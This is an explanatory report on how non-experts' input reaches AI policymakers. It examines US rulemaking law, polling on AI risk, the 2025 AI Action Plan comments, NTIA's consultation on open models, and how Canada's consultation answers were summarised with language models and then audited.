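# Can a non-expert's warnings about AI risk influence policymakers? How public input reaches AI governance

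## Who counts as a non-expert, and how the public can reach policymakers

AI governance is the laws, regulations and voluntary commitments that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislators, ministers and regulators write the binding rules, and they take much of their advice from the companies that make AI systems and the academics who study them. Members of the public also try to shape AI governance, some because they worry about their jobs or their children, and others because they fear that future systems could escape human control and do harm on a vast scale. They answer government calls for comment, write to their representatives, speak at council meetings and vote. Whether any of this changes policy depends heavily on the channel they use and on what counts as a change.

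In this report, a non-expert is someone who has no professional technical standing in AI and holds no public office. The term applies regardless of knowledge, so it includes both a schoolteacher who has followed AI safety research for five years and a voter who has never opened a chatbot. A policymaker is a legislator, minister, regulator or official who can propose, write, adopt or enforce rules.

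People often confuse being informed about AI, being affected by it and having authority, meaning the legal power to make or block a decision. An engineer at an AI company may understand a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) better than anyone in government but have no power to write a rule about it, while the chair of a legislative committee may have much of that power and only a vague idea of how the model works. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), can picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate and fears for his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He is affected by AI and knows his own trade. He lacks authority, though he has a vote and people who represent him.

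One reason to hear from people like Theusch is that ordinary people may see or feel the effects of AI differently from those who invest in it or build it, as Aaronson (2025) argues in *Talking to a Brick Wall*. Another is that the experts officials rely on have interests of their own. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) note in *Lost in Translation* that many of these experts work for the major suppliers of AI or have ties to them. But they also concede that the subject is complex and that useful comment requires well-informed citizens, which is the usual argument for leaving the subject to specialists.

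### The channels

The most formal route is a consultation, which is any official invitation to the public to comment on a policy. Anyone may respond, and the government decides what to do with the responses. People can also contact a legislator by letter, phone call or meeting without an invitation. Constituents, the people who live in the area a legislator represents, have an advantage because they can vote for or against that legislator. A third route is to testify, which means making a statement to a legislative committee. Committees in the US Congress normally choose their witnesses, so a member of the public has to get noticed first, but many state legislatures hear anyone who signs up.

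Campaign groups pool these efforts by drafting letters, booking meetings and sometimes supplying the wording of a bill. They also make the definition above harder to apply, since a movement of non-experts can hire lawyers and technical staff.

At a local hearing, residents speak to a council or planning board before it makes a decision, such as whether to permit a data centre, which houses the computers that AI runs on. The people listening often have the authority to decide on the permit themselves. For a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a group by lot to reflect the population. The group learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations, which the government is usually free to ignore. The public itself has authority to act only in elections, and that authority is limited. Voters can choose who holds office, or approve or reject a law in a ballot measure, but they cannot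 amend individual clauses of an AI bill.

### What an American agency owes to people who comment

The United States has two procedures for commenting through a government website that look almost identical to the commenter, but the law treats them very differently.

The first is notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress set up in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2011), an agency that wants to make a binding rule must publish notice of the proposal and give interested persons a chance to submit "written data, views, or arguments". It must consider these and issue a concise statement of basis and purpose with the final rule. The comment period typically lasts at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). The agency must respond to the "significant"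 comments. It may change the proposal in response, but it need not.

Courts have generally treated a comment as "significant" when it raises a point that, if correct, would give the agency reason to change the rule. One careful page from a nurse or a truck driver can therefore oblige an agency to answer. Volume matters little, so ten thousand copies of one form letter may create no more duty to respond than a single copy.

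The duty to respond to comments has also become stricter. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* recounts that for decades, courts treated an agency's responses as part of the evidence on whether its rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard for striking a rule down. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court described responding to significant comments as a procedural duty under the Act. On that reading, failing to respond to a significant comment is a legal flaw in its own right, which an opponent can challenge in court.

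A request for information is a government call for views that creates no legal duty to answer them. Section 553's obligations do not apply because the agency is not proposing a rule. An advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to test reactions before drafting a rule, is closer to rulemaking, but the Act does not mention it. According to the *Regulatory Glossary*, an agency cannot base a final rule on an advance notice alone and must still publish a proposal and take comments again. The White House used a request for information in 2025 to gather views for its AI Action Plan.

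The rulemaking duty also has gaps. Section 553 exempts general statements of policy, and it lets an agency skip the procedure for "good cause", such as an emergency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that agencies using the good cause exception often asked for comments after they had issued the rule. The exemption for policy statements probably matters more for AI, because a national strategy or voluntary guidelines can change what companies and agencies do without becoming a rule. No one is then required to respond to public comments.

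Aaronson's study covers one such case. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, asked the public some 52 questions about open AI models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Aaronson and Moreno counted 326 responses, 74% of them from individuals, though Aaronson found that most people who gave their names had a direct stake in the matter, for example as computer scientists, artists or teachers. The agency's final report in July 2024 gave no details of the public response, which was poor practice but broke no duty under section 553.

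### Five levels of participation

Practitioners often use the Spectrum of Public Participation, from the professional body International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), to describe how much influence a government offers the public beyond the legal minimum. Each of its five levels includes a promise to the public.

| Level | What officials aim to do | What they promise the public |
|---|---|---|
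| Inform | Give balanced, objective information about a problem and the options | We will keep you informed |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | We will listen, acknowledge your concerns and tell you how your input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with the public throughout, so that officials understand and consider its concerns | We will make sure the options directly reflect your concerns, and tell you how your input influenced the decision |
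| Collaborate | Act as partners at each stage, including the choice of solution | We will seek your advice on solutions and build it into decisions as far as possible |
| Empower | Place the final decision in the public's hands | We will carry out what you decide |

Even the second level includes a promise to explain what effect the public's input had, which a request for information does not legally require. Aaronson and Moreno used a longer version of the scale, with "acknowledge" and "responsive" between consult and involve, to rate AI consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. They placed all three at "acknowledge". Colombia's science ministry left its call open for just over a week, drew 73 responses and published the final roadmap six days after the call closed. The ministry said that citizens had improved the text, but the researchers found the draft's structure and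 content intact and no changes marked as coming from the public.

Australia is harder to judge than its rating suggests. Its government received 510 submissions, held roundtables and a town hall, and published a response that linked particular concerns to particular measures, including a temporary expert advisory group. Someone could fairly call that responsive. But the submissions the government took up came from the software company Salesforce and the Insurance Council of Australia as well as an anonymous individual, so we can't tell from the response what a member of the public achieved alone.

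### Steps of influence, and a test for cause

The spectrum measures only what officials offer, so to measure what people get, it is more useful to split influence into four steps. *Attention* means an official notices the input. *Agenda* means officials take up the issue, for instance by scheduling a committee hearing. *Text* means wording changes in a bill, rule or plan. *Decision* means a government adopts, blocks or drops a rule. Input can stall at any step, and most of it presumably stalls at the first. The steps don't always happen in this order. For example, an election may change a decision without anyone changing the text.

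Public input can reach a step in the policy process without causing the decision made there. The test is whether the decision would have been the same without the input.

A match between a public comment and a final rule is weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Suppose a state health department proposes a rule on AI systems that answer the phone in clinics. Maria, a retired bus driver, writes to ask that the system tell callers it is a machine. Four months later the final rule requires this, almost in her words. The same text could have come about in two ways. If the department's lawyers had added the sentence to an internal draft three weeks before her letter arrived, because the state hospital association had asked for it, the rule would have been the same without her letter. If instead the draft contained no such sentence, nobody else raised the point, and the department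 gave Maria's comment as its reason, her letter probably did cause the wording.

The test is harder to apply when many people send the same message. If 400 people had written the same letter, removing any one of them would change nothing, but removing all 400 might change a great deal. For a campaign, it therefore makes sense to compare what happened with what would have happened without the whole campaign.

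We can't observe what officials would have done without public input, so evidence of its influence is always indirect. Dated drafts help, as do comparisons with similar places where nobody campaigned, but the best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign contact with officials. An official's own account is useful but weaker, because politicians have an incentive to say they listened. For example, Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its roadmap included citizens' contributions, but they could not find those contributions in it.

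### Wide concern, low salience

Public opinion alone has not been enough to give the United States strict AI laws. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) conducted in late September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

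A single poll can mislead because answers vary with the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared five surveys that used random samples rather than volunteers. Wording did affect the answers, with 37% choosing a middle option when Pew Research Center offered one, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the concerned share was 37% in 2021 and that a majority of adults under 30 (55%) now share that view for the first time.

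In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Nearly half of the widely quoted total of 73% therefore gave the milder answer. The poll followed a burst of public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the numbers. Support for action was higher, with 86% saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

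None of this shows how much weight voters give AI relative to other issues when they choose a candidate, which political scientists call salience. AI's salience is low. In the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues. An AP-NORC survey reported in the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* (2026) found that about four in ten voters wanted Congress to prioritise new AI laws, while eight in ten wanted it to prioritise the cost of living.

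Those questions still let people call every issue important. When a survey makes people choose, few choose AI. In an earlier poll by The Argument, a political magazine, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July to name the country's most important problem in their own words, fewer than 1% mentioned advances in technology. Both polls predate the September warnings, so the figures may have risen since.

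That gap matters to politicians. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters in a district want stricter AI rules, but only two would change their vote over it. A representative who does nothing risks losing two votes, and may risk more by supporting rules that annoy a large employer. It is also unclear which party those two voters would choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest split almost evenly between the parties or had no preference. Making the debate more heated may not help either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study across several countries, tested competing political messages about AI and the economy. The messages moved people's policy views in the expected direction but made them less willing to take political action.

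Voters can come to care more about AI risk when a danger becomes concrete. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in The Argument that the risk stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs feared that this would take a crisis. Data centres may be a milder example. In Pew's election survey, 61% of voters said they disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, and 8% said they liked such leaders. That is a far more pointed judgement than most voters make about AI in general, and some of them had a chance to act on it in November 2026.

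## The 2025 call for comments on the US AI Action Plan

More than 10,000 people and organisations told the White House in early 2025 what they wanted from American AI policy. This is a good test of consultation because the government published the comments, so researchers could compare them with the plan that followed.

In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI and then gave his staff 180 days to write an AI action plan. On 6 February, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, asked for comments on the plan, and it closed the call on 15 March. Because the call was a request for information, OSTP did not have to reply to any comments. In a later statement, the White House listed academics, industry groups, companies and state, local and tribal governments among those it had wanted to hear from. The list did not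 mention ordinary members of the public, although anyone could comment. OpenAI head Sam Altman, New York governor Kathy Hochul and Paul McCartney each wrote or co-signed a comment, according to Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025).

On 24 April OSTP published 10,068 comments. It released the 28-page plan on 23 July, with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan has no legal force, but on the same day Trump issued three executive orders that bind federal agencies. They dealt with "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

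### Who wrote, and what they asked for

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, used AI to sort the comments. According to its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions, or about 93%. About 40% of these people gave no name or used an obvious pseudonym. About 95% of their letters concerned copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. AI companies train their models on enormous collections of text, images and music, often without asking the people who made them.

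IFP described more than 90% of the individual letters as extremely short, non-substantive and negative, but it was judging them as a source of policy ideas that an agency could carry out. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), applied a much looser standard and discarded only 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including a plea for data centres in Utah. Even without drafting a policy, a singer who writes two angry lines about AI companies using her recordings tells the government what she objects to. The paper singled out 463 comments of roughly this kind, which made no detailed recommendations but strongly opposed the way AI was developing. Many of these writers described AI training as theft, and some wanted development to stop altogether.

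Carvão and colleagues used a language model to label each comment by type of sender and by outlook. The model could assign up to two of six outlooks, which included "accelerationist" and "safety advocate". The researchers first tried models from OpenAI and Google, which agreed on about 99% of sender types and 85% of outlooks. This agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but two models can make the same mistake, and the researchers report only a few corrections by hand. Their study is also more useful for understanding organisations than individuals. All 45 submissions they chose for close reading came from organisations, and their "civil society" group combined individuals with universities, trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

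The letters are a poor guide to what Americans in general think, because people whose income is at stake have a strong reason to write and most people with a vaguer worry do not. An official who read only the 2025 letters would probably not have guessed how many adults want the government to keep AI under human control, which the AP-NORC poll later measured.

Something similar happened in 2023, when NTIA, which later ran the call on open AI models, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. The AI company Imbue used a language model to analyse about 1,200 comments from individuals, and checked the model's answers against those of human readers. In Imbue's *The need for trust*, intellectual property and personal finances top the list of worries, well ahead of uncontrollable systems. Three quarters of the commenters wanted regulation. About 21% described themselves as artists, who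 make up 1.6% of the American workforce.

Organisations and individuals asked the White House for very different things, and companies disagreed among themselves. OpenAI, Meta and Google wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Microsoft and IBM put more weight on public trust and voluntary standards, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed most rules written before a harm had occurred. Anthropic, unusually for a developer, wanted the government to require safety tests where there was evidence of critical national security risks. IFP found that frontier developers as a group tended not to discuss ethics, civil rights or evidence of AI's risks.

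The requests in the table come from the IFP and Harvard studies. The last column relies mainly on a comparison by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

| Who asked | Main requests | What the July plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Protection for copyrighted work | Nothing on copyright |
| Most large AI developers | Energy and data centres, light regulation, federal override of state laws | Faster permits, a bigger power grid, pressure on states through federal funding |
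| Universities | Money for basic research, computing power, AI education | AI education, help for researchers in getting resources |
| Civil rights and digital rights groups | Checks for bias, ways to challenge AI decisions, openness about government purchases | No guardrails on high-risk uses |
| Anthropic | Tests for national security risks, tighter export controls | Support for evaluations and strong emphasis on export controls, but no compulsory tests |

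### Comparing the comments with the plan

The IFP and Harvard studies came out before the plan, so they cannot show whose wishes it met. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the main topics in comments from individuals, academics, companies and other groups with those in the plan. It used word counts and topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by words that occur together. For example, if "artist", "stolen" and "consent" often appear in the same letters, while "grid", "permit" and "megawatt" appear together in others, the software treats each cluster of words as a topic and estimates how much of each document belongs to it. A researcher then decides what each topic is about.

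An analysis of the comments found that individuals were strongly concerned about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more interested in how to develop it. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns were less prominent.

This is useful evidence about whose subjects got into the plan, but weaker evidence about whose opinions did, because topic modelling can easily miss which side a writer takes. A resident who wants to stop a data centre and a company that wants to build one will use many of the same words. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) includes a topic model of AI policy documents that happens to show this problem with the plan itself. A single topic took the largest share of the plan's item on interpretability, or research into how AI systems work inside (26%), its item on AI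 adoption (23%) and Trump's order on AI exports (22%). Someone who fears losing control of AI would probably welcome the interpretability research but could well oppose faster adoption.

The IAPP compared what organisations wanted with what the plan recommended, which makes it easier to see whose requests the plan adopted. It gives the example of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Many organisations praised NIST's guidance on managing AI risks and wanted the government to keep or extend it. The plan also gives NIST a large role, but the White House wanted the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from that guidance. If we only counted the topics that the comments and the plan share, we would record an agreement on NIST that many of the commenters would dispute.

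The IAPP analysed only the 755 comments from organisations, which left out the individuals who sent nearly all the rest. It found that the plan matched widespread requests for AI education, energy infrastructure and cooperation between government and industry. But a national privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses were also among the most common requests, and the plan contained neither. Few organisations prioritised "woke AI", which the White House treated as urgent. So even among organisations, a request's popularity was a poor predictor of whether the plan adopted it. Requests seem to have done well when they suited what the administration already wanted.

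### Whether the comments shaped the plan

Even if the plan closely matched companies' requests, that would not show who influenced whom. Trump's January order had already set the goal of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". Vice President JD Vance criticised heavy regulation of AI at a February summit in Paris, in a speech that the plan quotes. The call had been open for only a few days by then, and companies still had more than a month to write their comments. A lobbyist who knows that the president wants to beat China will naturally present a power line permit as a way to do that. Some of the overlap therefore probably comes from companies adapting their requests to the White House's goals.

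OSTP also published no draft of the plan, so researchers can't compare it with the final version, as anyone can with a proposed rule in rulemaking. Outsiders therefore can't tell which passages OSTP staff had written or decided on before the comments arrived.

The plan's passage on state laws illustrates the difficulty. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, and to limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. Although this appears to give OpenAI, Meta and Google what they wanted, the passage would probably be there even if all three had missed the March deadline. The White House had also backed an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to put a moratorium on state AI laws, and large companies have lobbyists who can make their case in person.

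The plan's omissions are better evidence. Individuals sent roughly 8,800 letters about copyright, and the plan does not mention the subject, which is hard to reconcile with the letters having a large effect on the text. They could in theory have kept something out. Some organisations wanted the government to defend "fair use", the legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and the plan doesn't do that either. Perhaps thousands of angry artists made silence look safer. But nobody has published evidence of this, and Trump weakened that explanation on the day of the launch by arguing in his speech that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

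### Requests about AI risk

People who worried about dangerous AI had more success than the artists, at least in the text of the plan. Of the 4,784 recommendations that IFP extracted from organisations' submissions, 605 concerned gathering evidence of AI's risks, including standard tests for frontier models, a system for reporting incidents and money for interpretability research. In the plan, the White House included an item on investing in interpretability and gave the Commerce Department the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

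The IAPP called the plan's references to safeguards "slight nods". The phrase fairly describes the plan's regulatory content but understates the value of its research. If future AI systems might escape human control, finding out how they work is one of the more useful things a government can fund, and official recognition that they are poorly understood also has some value.

The requests that succeeded required little of companies. Research grants and government evaluations fit easily into a policy of American dominance, and a president who wants the military to use AI has his own reasons to want it reliable. The plan doesn't include compulsory testing, which would have restricted developers. One would expect this pattern if officials chose the safety proposals that suited their own goals.

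Non-experts are even less likely to have caused these passages. If about 95% of individual letters concerned copyright, fewer than 500 were entirely about something else, and only some of those could have been about catastrophic risk. Organisations had also asked for the same research and evaluations in much more detail. The item on interpretability would most likely have been included even if no non-expert had written in.

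### Three earlier consultations

Aaronson and Moreno were similarly gloomy about NTIA's call for comments on open AI models and the consultations in Australia and Colombia. They concluded that none of the three governments really changed its policy because of what people wrote.

They also criticised all three for hearing from less than 1% of the population, but almost no written consultation could reach 1%. The call on the AI Action Plan produced about three comments for every 100,000 Americans. A more serious problem is that respondents are often insiders. In Colombia, academics sent 42 of the 73 responses, and only one came from the "individuals" category. The science ministry had left its draft out of the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. Since the ministry had already consulted academics and business leaders, we can learn very little from its consultation about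 what non-experts can achieve.

Australia made more effort. Individuals sent 161 of the published submissions, and 345 people joined an online town hall. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that public interest may have been unusually high because of Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed money back from welfare recipients. A royal commission reported on the scheme while the consultation was open. Officials linked a temporary expert advisory group to the feedback. The group worked only until September 2024, and officials may have exaggerated the public's part in creating it, but the verdict of no change still looks too harsh here.

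Commenters on NTIA's call may have got what they wanted, which makes it the most interesting of the three. Aaronson found that most commenters, especially individuals, supported open models, though many also described risks. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, and then run the model or alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back.

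NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act on them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out permanently. In a summary, NTIA (2024) presented this as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available. New America's Open Technology Institute, a supporter of open models that had submitted a comment, published its approval the same day in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024).

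Aaronson nevertheless compared the process to talking to a brick wall and complained that NTIA's report barely referred to the comments. The report does lack a summary of them. She also tried to ask NTIA's staff how they had used the comments, but they cancelled the meeting. However, NTIA wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and on its meetings with outsiders, and the report's endnotes quote dozens of submissions.

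On 21 March 2024, six days before the call closed, Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, gave a speech about what the agency had learned so far. He stressed the importance of marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what closed models or a web search already pose. The July report uses marginal risk as its framework, and one endnote quotes more than a dozen commenters who had recommended the idea. This is fairly good evidence that comments affected the text, and much better than anything available for the AI Action Plan. It isn't conclusive, because academics had also been writing about marginal risk and the report cites their work.

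Non-experts can't take much credit for NTIA's recommendation. The endnotes mainly quote companies, think tanks, advocacy groups and specialists. Meta and GitHub were among the companies arguing for openness, and NTIA described its approach as consistent with long-standing government policy on access to digital technology. The agency would still have had plenty of support for the same recommendation without the 241 comments from individuals. It is therefore too strong to say either that NTIA ignored its commenters or that ordinary members of the public persuaded it.

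The commenters may also not have represented the public. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it and 30% had no opinion. The poll appeared under the name of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours tighter AI rules. Even so, the people who wrote to NTIA seem to have been much keener on open models than Americans in general, so a government that did what they asked could still have done something that most people with an opinion disliked.

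### How far the comments on the plan got

The individuals who wrote to the White House in 2025 barely reached the attention step of influence. When OSTP published the comments, its director, Michael Kratsios, praised their "huge volume" as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. The announcement gave examples of topics in the comments, including chip manufacturing, supply chains, workforce training and scientific research. It did not mention copyright, the subject of almost nine in ten of the comments OSTP received.

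The January order had put AI policy on the agenda before anyone submitted comments. Trump did mention copyright in his speech, but it was already a well-known dispute between artists and AI companies, and he said little to reassure the artists. Their letters had no visible effect on the plan's text, and nothing suggests that they changed the decision to adopt it. The plan does include passages that companies and research organisations had asked for, though they also had other ways to make those requests.

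## National consultations in Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada and the United Kingdom also consulted the public on AI. Each government received more than 11,000 responses and then published a report on them. Canada asked open questions and used AI to help summarise the answers. The UK asked people to choose between four options for copyright law, and only 3% of those who answered online chose the government's preferred option.

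### How Canada summarised 64,600 answers

In October 2025, Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), held a 30-day online consultation on a new national AI strategy. It asked 26 questions, and 11,383 people and organisations gave more than 64,600 answers, or about six each. According to the official summary, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), 83% of respondents answered as individuals. Most respondents were probably non-experts, although a third of the 1,860 who named their sector worked in technology. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, also appointed a task force of 28 people, mainly from companies and universities, who wrote 32 reports.

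Most of the questions were written on the assumption that Canada should want more AI. Fourteen of the 26 were about research, adoption, turning research into products and growing Canadian companies. One asked what support would make the country's AI champions "own the podium". Three were about safety and public trust. None asked whether Canada should slow down, so anyone who thought it should had to say so in answer to a question about something else.

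ISED first ran the answers through a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. Four language models, from the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then sorted the answers into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the results at several stages and wanted the models to categorise at least 90% of answers correctly, which allows for up to about 6,500 mistakes. The ministry used the models' text in its summary, sometimes word for word, and said this saved months of work.

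The summary doesn't give the number of people who held any view, which is a bigger problem than its sorting errors. ISED condensed the answers on safety and trust into six sentences, and wrote in the last that many people had expressed "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and wanted strict regulation and penalties. ISED's web page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, shortened the topic further to three bullet points and left out the scepticism. The law firm Baker McKenzie then passed on to its clients ISED's conclusion that respondents wanted a "balanced approach", in *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026).

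None of the six sentences mentions losing control of AI. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether few people raised the subject or ISED dropped it. But the ministry published the raw answers, so outsiders could count them themselves.

The technology news site BetaKit did this with keywords. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that 35.6% of entries contain words about economic benefits and 34.6% contain words about harms. That is a lot of concern, given how many of the questions were about growth. But keyword counts are crude. For example, BetaKit counted "ethical" as a sign of concern, and ISED had asked how to keep Canadian research "ethically grounded". Someone who borrowed that phrase to praise Canadian research would have been counted as worried. BetaKit also asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, but the minister's office didn't say.

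### Testing the summaries

Sachit Mahajan, a researcher at ETH Zurich, tested more carefully how well an official summary covers the views that people sent in (*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, 2026). He compared ISED's summaries on education and public trust with the original answers. He first removed answers that were in French, very short, duplicated or off topic, which left 5,253 texts from 2,861 people.

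The method has three steps:

1. Software called an embedding model turns each person's text, and each sentence of the summary, into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. The researcher calculates the cosine similarity between the person's vector and the vector of each summary sentence. To do this, he multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of both vectors. The answer is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
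3. The person's coverage score is the highest of these similarities. One closely matching sentence is therefore enough for a high score.

Mahajan's main model used 3,072 numbers for each text, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number measures how much a text is about training workers and the second how much it is about distrust of technology companies, although single numbers in a real model don't have such neat meanings. Suppose also that a summary has two sentences, with the vectors (1, 0) and (4, 3). The first sentence is only about training, while the second is about both training and distrust.

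Ana asks for training courses and strict checks on companies, and her answer has the vector (3, 4). Its similarity to the first sentence is 3 ÷ (5 × 1) = 0.6. Its similarity to the second is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, so her coverage is 0.96. Ben writes only that he doesn't trust the companies, so his answer has the vector (0, 1). Its similarities to the two sentences are 0 and 3 ÷ (1 × 5) = 0.6, so his coverage is 0.6. The summary covers Ana's answer better than Ben's, even though the second sentence is partly about his subject.

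In the abstract of the paper's latest version, Mahajan reports that ISED's summaries had higher average coverage than random text of the same length, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The ministry's summaries therefore seem to have been at least as good as chance on average, which is reassuring, though chance is a low standard.

In the first version, from April 2026, Mahajan had reported the opposite. He drew six people at random, treated their answers as a summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. Average coverage for education was 0.514 with the official summary and 0.565 with the random answers. For trust, the figures were 0.533 and 0.579. But the comparison was probably unfair to ISED. Each person's answers to as many as three questions were combined and treated as one sentence, which could be much longer than a sentence in the official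 summary and cover more subjects. The later version removed that advantage, and the result reversed. The claim that Canada's AI summaries did worse than chance is therefore based on the older test.

Mahajan also reported in April that the summaries had effectively excluded 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust. He counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, below the average. About 16% of scores are that low in any bell-shaped distribution, so these percentages are almost useless for judging the summaries. If ISED had improved a summary enough to raise everyone's score by 0.2, the cut-off would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would still have counted as excluded.

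Looking at whose scores were low is much more informative. Mahajan used software to group similar answers, and a language model then named each group based on its ten most typical answers. The table shows the groups with the clearest results in the April version.

| Topic | Group of answers | Number of people | Share below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
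| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
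| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

Critical and distrustful answers had the worst coverage. The summary almost certainly contained something close to the view of a respondent who wanted more digital training, but probably nothing like the view of one who thought nobody could hold technology companies to account. In the later abstract, Mahajan singles out the same two groups that scored lowest in April, so the finding held under a different test.

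But the summaries covered some dissenting views well. Nearly everyone in the group that was sceptical about AI in education had good coverage. On trust, Mahajan's totals imply that at most about ten of the 415 people who doubted that AI was trustworthy scored low, presumably because ISED had written a sentence about scepticism. Half the people who asked for transparency and regulation scored badly, even though the summary of that topic begins with transparency and governance. Either the group's name describes it poorly or the scores partly reflect how people wrote. The second explanation has some support, since the shortest fifth of answers scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones.

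A low score also doesn't prove that the ministry left a view out. Mahajan gives the example of a person who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. If the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the person's score will be middling even though the summary includes the point in milder words. He also compared each answer with only six sentences, and elsewhere in the document ISED wrote that people were divided between optimism and scepticism.

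Of the 2,392 people who wrote about both education and trust, 154 scored below the cut-off on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan worries that AI summaries could make some citizens invisible across many areas of policy because of their writing style. That is possible, but people who reject AI altogether would probably say so on both topics, which would produce the same pattern.

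His argument based on vocabulary is weaker. About 80% of the key phrases in the summaries also appear in people's answers, but only 13% to 18% of the key phrases in the answers appear in the summaries. He calls this inconsistent with good-faith compression, but any honest six-sentence summary of 2,500 answers would mostly use phrases found in the answers and leave out most of the others.

ISED could still have covered the submissions better in a summary of the same length. In the later version, Mahajan built summaries of that length from sentences in some of the submissions and tested them on submissions the software had not used. These summaries had better coverage both on average and for the people with the lowest scores. A string of quotations might be awkward to read, but it could show officials which views their own draft had missed.

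### What critics said about the Canadian process

Many of the objections were about how the consultation was run before any AI read the responses. More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking the government to extend the deadline, rewrite the survey and make the task force more representative. Legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The task force also struggled with the timetable, and its reports did not appear until February, but the public got no extension. Some critics boycotted the consultation and set up their own, the People's Consultation on AI. Their absence may have made the official responses more favourable to AI.

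In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, political scientist Blair Attard-Frost accused ISED of presenting a "false consensus" in place of real disagreements. In the summary, respondents and the task force call for both strong safeguards and faster adoption, but ISED didn't say how many people wanted each or how it would choose when the two conflict. Attard-Frost also wanted to know what prompts ISED had given the models and how staff had checked the results, which ISED hadn't explained.

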